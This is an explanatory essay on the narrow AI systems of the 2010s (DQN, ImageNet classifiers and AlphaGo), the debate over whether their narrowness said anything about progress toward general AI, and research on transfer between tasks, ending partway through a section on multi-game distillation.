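# One model per task: narrow superhuman systems and the arrival of multitask foundation models

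## What "one model per task" meant in the 2010s

A narrow AI system is trained to perform one task or a small fixed set of tasks. The best-known AI systems of the 2010s were nearly all narrow. One program played Go at world-champion level and another put names to photographs, but neither could do anything else. Many AI researchers concluded that superhuman skill at single tasks showed nothing about progress towards general AI, meaning a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems people can. This inference is the narrowness argument. During the 2020s, single models arrived that write, translate, program, describe pictures and control robots, so the argument can now be checked against events. Much of the disagreement over it comes from loose use of the word "general". Three systems from the 2010s, DQN (which played Atari games), the ImageNet classifiers and AlphaGo, show where the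 word is used loosely.

### Weights, training and tasks

All three rest on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another. The calculation runs through a series of layers, multiplying and adding with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, in advance. Two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different abilities if their weights differ.

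Training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error L in its output, and shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

where α, the step size, is small. After millions of such steps the weights hold whatever the network has learned. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist, contrasted this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, a column of March 2016. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its method of judging positions by hand, and they could add a rule for a particular position whenever they liked. AlphaGo's programmers had no such option, since its knowledge was implicit in the weights. For the same reason nobody could lift a useful rule out of AlphaGo and hand it to a chess program.

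A network's task consists of an input format, an output format and a standard of success, such as a correct label or a won game.

### DQN and the Atari games

In February 2015 Google DeepMind, a London AI company, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600 console. It received only the raw screen pixels, the set of available actions and the game score (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015), with no information about what a ball or a wall was.

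The pixels went into the network, and out came one number for each joystick action. This number, written Q(s, a), estimated the total future score from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards, with distant points counting for less than near ones. The program normally took the action with the highest number. To improve the estimates, training compared Q(s, a) with

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

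that is, the points r that the action had just earned, plus the estimate for the best action in the situation s′ that followed, shrunk by a factor γ a little below 1. The gap between the two was the error to reduce. DQN also stored its past play and trained on samples drawn from the store, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind switched that off, performance fell severely.

DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games. It outscored earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, it passed 75% on more than half of the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

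DeepMind used the same architecture and tuning settings for all 49 games but trained a separate network, with its own weights, for each one. The network that learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout therefore learned nothing about car racing or boxing. A new game required no new engineering, only training another network from scratch.

### ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. For the classification task, the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single correct label out of 1,000. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and chose them so that none was a subtype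 of another. The list stayed fixed during each year's contest but could change between years. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 categories, dropping entries such as "New Zealand beach" because a beach is hard to draw a box around.

The network that made deep learning famous came out of this competition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million weights, and five of its layers were convolutional, which means that they look for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. A photograph went in as a grid of pixel values. At the far end, a step called a softmax turned 1,000 raw scores z into 1,000 probabilities:

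p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

For a little over four test photographs in five, the right label was among the network's five likeliest.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so "none of these" is not a possible answer. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers, and found that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories and 33.3% fit more than one. One picture officially labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. The official label often reflects the search query that found the photograph. The networks had therefore trained to pick the expected entry from a list, which is a much narrower task than "recognising what is in a picture", as people understood the achievement.

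Recognising different categories required new labelled photographs and at least a new final layer. Russakovsky and colleagues treated locating an object as a separate task from naming it, and annotators also had to draw boxes around objects. For the harder task of finding every object in a scene, they collected new photographs with broad queries such as "African safari", used a different list of 200 categories, and scored the answers differently.

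### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes in full the version that played Fan Hui, which combined two kinds of neural network with a search program.

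The policy network proposed moves by assigning a probability to each legal one. Its input was a stack of 48 grids, each 19 by 19, that recorded facts about every point on the board, such as whose stone was there, how many turns ago it was placed, and how many empty points adjoined its group. Two grids marked whether a move would win or escape a "ladder", a zigzag chase specific to Go. The value network took the same stack, plus one grid for the colour to play, and returned a single number predicting who would win.

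DeepMind trained these in stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from 160,000 games played online. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and the network ended up matching the human move 57.0% of the time.
2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself for a day, 1.28 million games in all, and training made the moves of the winning side more likely. The result beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
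3. The value network trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. An earlier attempt had used whole human games, and the network had simply memorised how they ended.

During a match, the search program ran thousands of simulations per move. Each simulation followed a path down a tree of possible moves, at every step choosing the move with the highest Q + u. Q was the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u was a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P was the policy network's probability for the move and N was the number of previous visits. The program therefore explored promising moves first and turned to less-visited ones later. When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end by a much cruder policy. It then used this average to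 update Q for each move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most.

Little of this would have carried over to chess. DeepMind could have kept the search method and training procedure, but it would have needed new input grids, a new move format, a new rules simulator, a new collection of expert games and entirely new weights. The system was narrow even within Go. White receives compensation points for moving second, and the value network had trained only on games where this compensation was 7.5 points. Silver and colleagues therefore kept the 7.5 points when they staged handicap games against other programs, contrary to the usual handicap rules.

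Less of AlphaGo's skill came from hand-coded knowledge of Go than the ladder grids suggest. With only the raw board and the move history as input, the policy network still predicted 55.7% of human moves. Most of what was specific to Go was in the weights, which were learned in training.

### Fine-tuning and transfer

Training for a new task does not always have to start from random weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new data. AlphaGo's second training stage did this by starting the self-play network with the weights learned from human games, though the game was still Go. An engineer could also take an ImageNet classifier, replace its 1,000-way final layer with a ten-way one, and train it on ten kinds of skin blemish.

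Whether the old weights help depends on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance or learning speed at another. Transfer is positive if the earlier training helps and negative if it hurts, and it is hard to predict which will happen. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports both in tests of Gato, a DeepMind network built for many tasks at once. Training first on only text and pictures made a network worse at a simulated assembly job than no earlier training, but it helped with gathering apples in a simulated 3D world, perhaps because that world looks somewhat like a photograph. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with random initial weights seemed to do better than any trained first on something else.

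DQN's 49 networks cannot settle the matter for Atari in either direction. Each of them started fresh, so no transfer could take place.

### What "general" can mean

Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". In *AlphaGo*, which announced the system, Hassabis (2016) also described its methods as general-purpose and hoped to extend them to climate modelling and disease analysis. A sceptic might reply that AlphaGo could not play noughts and crosses. These statements are compatible because "general" can describe at least three different things.

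- **A general method** is a learning procedure that works on many tasks, though it may produce a separate network for each. Given data D₁ to D₄₉ from 49 games, the method yields 49 sets of weights, one per game.
- **A generalist model** is one network that performs many kinds of task with the same weights. All the data go into one training run and one set of weights comes out.
- **Competence at new tasks** means that a trained network, with its weights left as they are, succeeds at something that was not in its training data at all.

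DQN was an impressively general method, since the same settings worked for boxing, shooting and driving games, but it was not a generalist model. In discussing earlier work, Reed and colleagues distinguish a shared multi-task architecture from "one single neural network with the same weights for all tasks", and they put DQN in the first category, along with the leading programs for board games. DQN also lacked competence at new tasks. The Breakout network would have produced numbers if given the screen of another game, but its training had not tied those numbers to that game's score.

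AlphaGo is a weaker example of a general method than DQN. It used general techniques, but it also included parts that made sense only for Go. DeepMind removed these only in later versions, which led to AlphaZero. In 2016, Scientific American wrote that DeepMind was probably contemplating a single program that could play chess, checkers and Go.

Researchers in the 2010s usually trained one network per task. Reed and colleagues list several exceptions, including a 2017 network trained jointly on eight speech, image and text tasks, and agents from 2018 onwards that did well across many tasks within a single domain such as Atari.

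The number of tasks a model performs also depends partly on convention. An ImageNet classifier uses a single set of weights to distinguish a thousand categories, including barbershops, piers and several kinds of snake. One could call this a thousand tasks, but the usual count is one because the input, output and scoring are the same for every category. For similar reasons, handling an unfamiliar photograph or Go position counts as generalisation within a task rather than competence at a new one. Any useful network needs this kind of generalisation, which AlphaGo's value network at first lacked.

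A generalist model is not necessarily competent at new tasks either. A single network trained on all 49 Atari games might play every one of them well and still fail at a fiftieth. To test for this, researchers have to keep some tasks out of the training data, try the network on them afterwards, and decide whether to allow it any further training first. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks from Gato's training data, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each before measuring its performance.

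## The argument from narrowness, premise by premise

Nobody in the 2010s set out the narrowness argument as a formal proof. Its parts appeared separately, in essays, interviews and submissions to government, mostly in the years around AlphaGo's victories. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Each successful AI system performs one task.
2. The skill it has learned does not transfer to other tasks.
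3. A neural network cannot add skills one at a time, because training on a new task destroys what it learned on the old one.
4. General intelligence is therefore a separate problem, and success at narrow tasks does not advance it.
5. Narrow successes therefore give no reason to fear general AI.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims about the systems of the time. Step 4 is an inference from them, and step 5 applies that inference to the debate about AI risk. Few people endorsed all five. Step 3 came from research on catastrophic forgetting and rarely came up in public commentary, where people mostly pointed out that AlphaGo could only play Go.

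### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave the best-known version of the argument. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he argued that when people see a machine perform a task well, they credit it with the wider competence a person would need to perform that well. He partly blamed what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "think" and "intelligence", which have many meanings packed into them.

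Brooks used chess as one example. By 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher rankings than any human had ever reached. They searched through possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions by rules of thumb. A human teacher can explain why a type of move is good, but these programs could only show that a move led to a part of the search tree where the opponent had worse options. Brooks concluded that better performance of this kind brought machines no closer to competence in chess.

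Brooks (2017) made the same point about image labelling. If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer questions of any kind. (Language models that accept pictures now can.)

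A person who labels the photograph correctly can almost certainly answer the questions about Frisbees too. An image classifier that can only output labels cannot answer them, however accurate its labels are. Brooks's point is therefore about what an observer may infer from a performance, and it places no limit on what a machine could learn with different training.

Brooks also claimed, too broadly, that machine learning needed special code for the input, special training data and a custom learning structure for each new problem domain. That describes AlphaGo, which took in grids of Go facts, better than it describes DQN, which used one design for 49 games. His claim that a small rule change would throw off AlphaGo but not a good human player was better supported, because AlphaGo's value network had trained with only one size of compensation for White.

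Later events in Go supported the distinction. In February 2023 Marcus discussed an amateur's defeat of a top Go program in *David beats Go-liath*, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said people had been "far too hasty" in calling machines superhuman. A program that beats champions can evidently still have gaps that an amateur can exploit. More recently, the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2025) listed the failure to make this distinction among the errors described in Brooks's 2017 essay that he thought most relevant to the present excitement about AI.

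Brooks accepted step 4 more readily for some technologies than for others. He was sure that brute-force chess was a dead end but much less sure about deep learning. Researchers were trying to add attention and a sense of spatial structure to deep learning, and in 2015 Brooks wrote that nobody knew how hard this would be or whether the approach would reach a dead end. He recalled that many researchers had once wrongly seen no future in backpropagation, the older algorithm from which deep learning grew.

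### What people said about AlphaGo

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was among the first to respond when DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat in January 2016. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) had already complained that learning to detect a cat from 10 million video frames was a long way from understanding what a cat is. He now pointed out that Fan Hui ranked only 633rd in the world. He compared the result to a robot beating the 633rd-best tennis professional, which would be impressive but would not mean the robot had mastered tennis.

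The ranking stopped mattering two months later, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but Marcus had other objections. An excerpt from his essay in Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over* argues that AlphaGo was a hybrid that also relied on search, so the match was not the resounding win for neural networks over older kinds of AI that it was commonly taken to be. Business Insider India's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* (2016) quoted him on what he considered the real question, whether the technology could move from games to the real world. In the same article, Martin Müller, who studies board-game programs at the University of Alberta, was blunter: "it's not Skynet - it's a Go program", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

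John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, gave more technical reasons. Langford, in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, objected to online commentary claiming that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Specialists had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search, the family of search methods that AlphaGo used, worked unusually well in Go. He therefore thought it unclear whether AlphaGo's approach would extend even to other board games. (It did: its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi too, with a separate network for each game.)

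Langford's other reason concerned exploration, meaning how a program finds out which actions lead to rewards. DQN's results were unimpressive on about a quarter of the Atari games, and he suspected that this was because it explored only locally, by trying a random action now and then. This works when points come quickly. But if the first reward requires ten exact moves in a row, with four choices at each, random play succeeds roughly once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). Researchers had proved that strategies which deliberately seek out unvisited situations can be exponentially more efficient, but those strategies relied on a table of situations, and nobody yet had a practical way to combine them with a network that generalises between situations.

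He described exploration as only one of several significant obstacles to what he would consider real AI. He thought people working on the techniques generally understood this, but he worried that exaggerated press reports would set the field up for disappointment.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, summed up step 1 when he called the systems of the day "narrow savants" in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview in Scientific American. He considered variety the hallmark of human intelligence, since people can play Go, cross the street and make a decent omelette. He also accepted step 2. Webb (2017), in *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, quoted him as saying that superhuman success at Go does not translate into even human-level performance across a broad range of tasks.

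Etzioni backed this up with a test. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass a standard eighth-grade science exam, which American pupils take at about 13. More than 780 teams worked for several months, and none scored above 60%, though the questions were all multiple choice. The better programs looked for words that often appear together. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could pick the bat because "iron" and "electricity" appear together in many documents.

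Etzioni also pointed out how much of AlphaGo was human work. People had designed its networks and chosen its training data. *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress* (Vanian, 2016) reported that he called machine learning "99% human work" at a conference in May 2016. AlphaGo was trained on 30 million positions, but a student preparing for an exam cannot study 30 million past papers marked as successes or failures. This objection goes beyond narrowness. Etzioni thought that deep learning was unbeatable where labelled data were plentiful, but that much of intelligence consists of learning where they are scarce.

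Professional bodies made similar arguments when the White House asked for public comments on AI in the summer of 2016. Several of the comments are reproduced in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that successes in "narrowly structured problems" such as AlphaGo's had led to a false perception that AI systems possess general, transferable, human-level intelligence. Sven Koenig, replying for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that most experts agreed AI worked well only in specialised domains.

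### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinated American science policy, drew on the comments and five public workshops for *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the fullest official statement of the narrowness argument. The Council counted AI as general only if it reached human level across the full range of cognitive tasks, and wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate such AI from the narrow AI of the day.

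The Council's first reason was that many decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway. Its second was that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so researchers had found it infeasible to extend any one solution to general intelligence. The Council reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and agreed with them. The cover letter went further and called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before October 2036.

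The Council's own notes show that experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. Their estimates of the arrival date ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In one survey of AI researchers, half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Etzioni polled the fellows of AAAI and found them more sceptical. None expected a computer as smart as people within 10 years, 67% chose 25 years and beyond, and 25% said never. The Council also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The Council saw the long history of excessive optimism about AI as a reason for caution, but such a poor forecasting record is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow progress.

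At the workshops, officials asked researchers which milestones would indicate that general AI might be approaching. The answers fell into three groups:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system would gradually cover a wider range of less structured work. The example was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- **Unified methods.** AI used separate techniques for different kinds of problem, and a single method would take over applications that had previously needed several.
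- **Specific technical problems, above all transfer learning.** A model trained to translate English into Spanish might, for example, use what it had learned to pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

These answers rest on conflicting ideas of how general AI would come about. Researchers who named broader tasks expected narrow systems to widen gradually into general ones. Those who named transfer learning said general AI would come from solving particular hard problems, not from widening narrow systems or unifying methods. The people the officials consulted broadly agreed that general AI was not close, but disagreed about whether narrow AI could grow into it.

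Transfer was the milestone they cited most often, and it was slow to come. Miles Brundage, a researcher who published yearly AI forecasts, had predicted a 70% chance of impressive progress in transfer learning during 2017. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, marked the prediction false after consulting a specialist, though he admitted he had worded it too vaguely. So step 2 still looked sound at the start of 2018.

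### A modest claim and a strong one

Commentators drew two conclusions from this, often without separating them. The modest one is that AlphaGo does not show that general AI is near, and the strong one is that expanding narrow systems will never lead to general AI. Langford and Smith argued for the modest conclusion, as did Marcus in his comments on the Fan Hui match. The Council's chasm passage is closer to the strong conclusion, which is also step 4 of the argument.

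The modest claim follows fairly well from steps 1 and 2. Bayes' rule gives the effect that a Go victory should have on someone's estimate:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(victory | general AI is near) / P(victory | general AI is far off)

Suppose that in 2015 someone put the chance of general AI within 20 years at 10%. If a program could master Go without the other abilities general intelligence requires, the victory was about as likely whether or not general AI was less than 20 years away. The ratio of those two likelihoods is then close to 1, and the estimate stays at about 10%. Steps 1 and 2 are reasons to think this was roughly the situation.

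The fraction need not be exactly 1. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected computers to master Go within a decade (Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). A surprise on that scale is some evidence that learning methods were stronger than people had assumed. If AlphaGo's victory was three times as likely in a world where general AI was near as in one where it was not, the odds become 3 to 9 and the estimate rises to 25%. Even then, the victory would not have shown that general AI was near, so the modest claim still holds. But the calculation does not support the view that general AI was far off, which had to rest on the historical record and the expert polls.

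The strong claim is harder to assess because "expanding narrow systems" can mean two things. One is to take a trained network, such as AlphaGo's, and teach it chess, then translation, then driving. Steps 2 and 3 are serious objections to this plan, because the Go skill would help little with driving, and training on driving would damage the Go skill.

The other is to keep the learning method and train a new network on many tasks from the beginning. Steps 1 to 3 provide little evidence about whether that would work. Each DQN network played only one game because DeepMind had trained it on only one. We can't infer how well a broadly trained network would transfer from the weak transfer of narrowly trained ones. And forgetting occurs when a network learns tasks in sequence, whereas a network that sees examples of every task throughout its training keeps practising all of them.

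The strong claim follows from steps 1 to 3 only with a further premise, that the learning methods themselves kept systems narrow and that more varied data or larger networks would not have helped. The Council's historical evidence supports this premise only weakly, because it covered many decades of research, while the wave of progress the Council was describing had begun around 2010. The Council's other reason, that each application seemed to need its own methods, was already doubtful after DQN.

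Marcus (2018) later argued for the missing premise directly, writing that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach general AI. This argument is about the limits of a method, and whether existing systems are narrow or broad doesn't settle whether it is right.

### Replies at the time

In 2016, several researchers were already looking beyond the trained systems to the methods behind them. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that AlphaGo's combination of learning and search seemed general enough to apply outside games. AI researcher Bart Selman described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and algorithmic search, and saw tremendous potential in merging such techniques. Marcus had cited the same hybrid design to deny neural networks full credit for the win. By the standard of the White House workshops,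 though, the design counts in AlphaGo's favour, because combining separate methods was one of the steps researchers expected on the way to general AI.

During the Lee Sedol match, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, stressed that AlphaGo's core technology resembled DQN's (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). DeepMind had not needed experts on each Atari game to build DQN. As far as he knew, it also had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs for AlphaGo, or used many of the refinements that had made the best existing programs strong.

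He was continuing a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one company with one big insight could leap ahead of everyone else, not answering the narrowness argument. Still, his observation counts against step 4. If similar methods worked for both Atari and Go, then work on Atari had advanced something besides Atari. His observation does not affect steps 1 and 2 because, as Brundage explained, the "single system" of Atari research was single only before training.

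After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying his post was at least partly invalidated. The loss undermined his suggestion that AlphaGo's odd-looking moves were too good for people to understand, and he now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". The loss was not evidence about how widely AlphaGo's methods applied.

Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim in January, when he took the Fan Hui result as a sign that neural networks were touching on foundational parts of human intelligence. Readers on the forum LessWrong argued over this claim while discussing Hassabis's announcement of AlphaGo. One objected that when programs first beat professionals at draughts or chess, someone could have said by the same reasoning that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. In Go, as in chess, the rules are fixed and the players can see the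 whole position, and such games are a small part of what people do. People can also learn from a single example and cope with changing surroundings, which neural networks of the time could not do without extensive engineering for each task.

Another reader answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had reached human level at both images and Go might extend to the rest. The objector replied that a laptop also runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuitry. The comparison with chess is a good reason to distrust excitement over a single game, but by 2016 deep learning had worked for photographs, Atari and Go with the same basic kind of training. Deep Blue's rules for judging chess positions were no use for recognising photographs.

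Hibbard (2016) replied to the White House report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, arguing that minds have a physical basis and that technology will therefore eventually produce brains as good as ours or better. This missed the point in dispute, because Brooks and Marcus both accepted that machines could think in principle and doubted only that the methods of the day were close to achieving it.

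A reader in the LessWrong discussion made the more useful suggestion that neural networks could now match people at any well-specified task, given enough training data. Go was ideal because a program can produce as many games as it needs by playing against itself. Others doubted that enough data would always exist. Records of the American economy in the 1950s, for instance, may be of little use for predicting it today. If the first reader was right, the next obstacle was to find or generate suitable data for other tasks and to learn more from less of it, which is a more ordinary research problem than crossing a chasm.

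## Did learned skills transfer between tasks?

Step 2 of the narrowness argument is that a system's learned skill does not transfer to other tasks. By 2016, when Etzioni and the White House's advisers relied on this step, researchers had been measuring transfer for several years. Their results for photographs were very different from those for games.

### Reusing ImageNet features

An image classifier computes a list of numbers, called features, at every layer between the pixels and the final labels. Each feature measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a furry texture, appears in the picture. If the features are useful beyond the 1,000 ImageNet categories, an engineer can discard the labels and build a system for another task on them.

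Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tried this with OverFeat, a publicly available network trained on ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed, ran each picture through it, and took 4,096 features from one of its late layers. For each new classification task they trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. To find photographs of the same object, they measured the distance between the pictures' features, without training a classifier. They chose tasks increasingly different from ImageNet classification and compared their scores with those of systems that specialists had designed for each task.

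| Task | OverFeat features | Best listed method without a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| 200 bird species | 61.8% | 56.8% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| 9 attributes of people, such as wearing a hat | 73.0% | 69.9% |
| Finding other photographs of the same sculpture | 42.3% | 45.4% |

The rival systems were elaborate. The one for indoor scenes took weeks to train, and the one for birds relied on photographs in which people had marked the body parts. But OverFeat's advantage partly depended on the standard technique of adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. Without those copies, the OverFeat features did worse than the best rival on scenes, birds and flowers.

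The features learned on ImageNet transferred, but each classification task, such as naming flowers, still needed its own labelled photographs and its own classifier. Most of the learning had already taken place on ImageNet, and nobody had to repeat it.

### Why early layers transfer better than late ones

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how much each layer contributes to transfer. They split the ImageNet categories at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 categories and about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, kept their weights fixed, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on B. If the new network did as well on B as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for both halves.

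Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when the third layer was also copied, and fell more from the fourth onwards. With seven copied layers, it was 8% lower. Yosinski and colleagues then made the two halves of the dataset as different as they could, with man-made objects in one and natural things in the other, and the drop grew to 25%.

The first layer of an image network nearly always learns to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour, whatever photographs it trains on. Every photograph contains edges and colours, so these features are useful for almost any visual task. In the last layer, each output stands for one category. The layers in between become gradually more specialised, so a late feature that helps to distinguish two breeds of dog may not help to recognise teapots.

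Some of the apparent failure of transfer came from freezing the copied layers rather than from their specialisation. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5, even though the task had not changed. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers alone did not recover that combination.

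When the copied layers could keep learning, the loss turned into a gain. Networks that started from A's layers and then trained fully on B beat networks trained only on B by 1.6% on average. Controls that started from B's own layers trained for just as long without the same benefit, so longer training does not explain the gain. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) later traced part of the benefit to steadier training and found that transfer depends on how similar both the pictures and the labels are.

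### Small changes to games

Game-playing agents did much worse. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and then tested it on altered versions with no further training. Its average score was 0.6 when the paddle was a few pixels higher, 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 when the bricks kept reappearing in new places.

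Kansky and colleagues, of the AI company Vicarious, were presenting a rival system, the Schema Network. It learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and planned its moves by working backwards from a reward. It scored 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 on the same three versions. It needed a separate vision program to supply a list of objects, but giving A3C similar information improved its score on the raised paddle only to 11.1.

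This is weaker evidence against A3C than it looks. Kansky and colleagues trained it on only 200,000 frames and did not report its score on standard Breakout. Some of its failures may therefore reflect poor play in general rather than an inability to transfer what it learned. Its scores also varied widely from one game to the next.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran a better-controlled test in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. Many Atari games include alternative modes. The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on a game's default mode, tested it on another mode, and compared it with a DQN trained for just as long on that other mode. In a Space Invaders mode where the shields slide from side to side, the transferred network scored 259 and the specially trained one scored 754. In a mode of the road-crossing game Freeway where the cars change speed, the scores were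 15.8 and 29.9.

Pong shows how an agent can play a game well but do badly when the game changes slightly. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position roughly reveals the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and play worse when an experimenter hides it or holds it still. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found similar drops across 17 Atari games, mostly on changes that should have made the games easier, such as stopping all the traffic in Freeway. This weakness in single-game agents thus persisted beyond the 2010s, although one type of agent, IMPALA, still averaged above human level on the altered games.

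### New levels of the same game

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues asked whether more varied training would help. They built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The rules stay the same, but a program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want and save some for testing.

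Agents that trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, because they had largely memorised the training levels. With 16,000 training levels and the same amount of practice, the same network completed 89% of the training levels and 88% of new ones. A deeper network completed 98% of both. Maze-running agents did as well on new mazes as on training mazes only when they trained on about 128,000 mazes.

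A new CoinRun level is not usually counted as a new task, so the agents that trained on 100 levels were narrower than step 2 requires. But more levels and a better network fixed this, with no change to the basic learning method. DQN's training on Breakout was an extreme version of the 100-level case, because the game's layout was always the same. An ImageNet classifier, by contrast, trained on more than a million different photographs.

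Differences in the test rules also exaggerated the gap between vision and games. Razavian and colleagues trained a new classifier for every classification task, whereas the tests on altered games allowed no further training. Without a new classifier, OverFeat could not have classified a flower outside its 1,000 categories either. When Farebrother and colleagues did allow further training, DQN learned new game modes considerably faster when it started from its old features, provided the original training had included measures against memorisation.

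### Many games in one network

A single network that learned many games at once might pick up features the games share. The obvious way to build one was to train DQN on experience from several games in turn. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) reported that in early trials with ten games, a DQN trained this way did no better than chance on most of them.

They avoided the problem by training a separate DQN expert for each game and then teaching one new network, the student, to imitate all the experts. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, independently developed much the same idea. Both methods use a softmax to convert an expert's estimates Q(s, a) into probabilities for the possible actions, which the student learns to reproduce. Because these probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, a game that awards thousands of points no longer produces much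 larger targets than one that awards a handful.

Rusu and colleagues' student played ten games at 89% of its teachers' level on average, though results ranged from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. The student was four times the size of one teacher and had a separate set of final layers for each game. Parisotto and colleagues' student, Actor-Mimic, used the same weights for all eight of its games and was no larger than one expert. It beat the experts' average scores on three games but scored only 28% of the expert's average on Seaquest.

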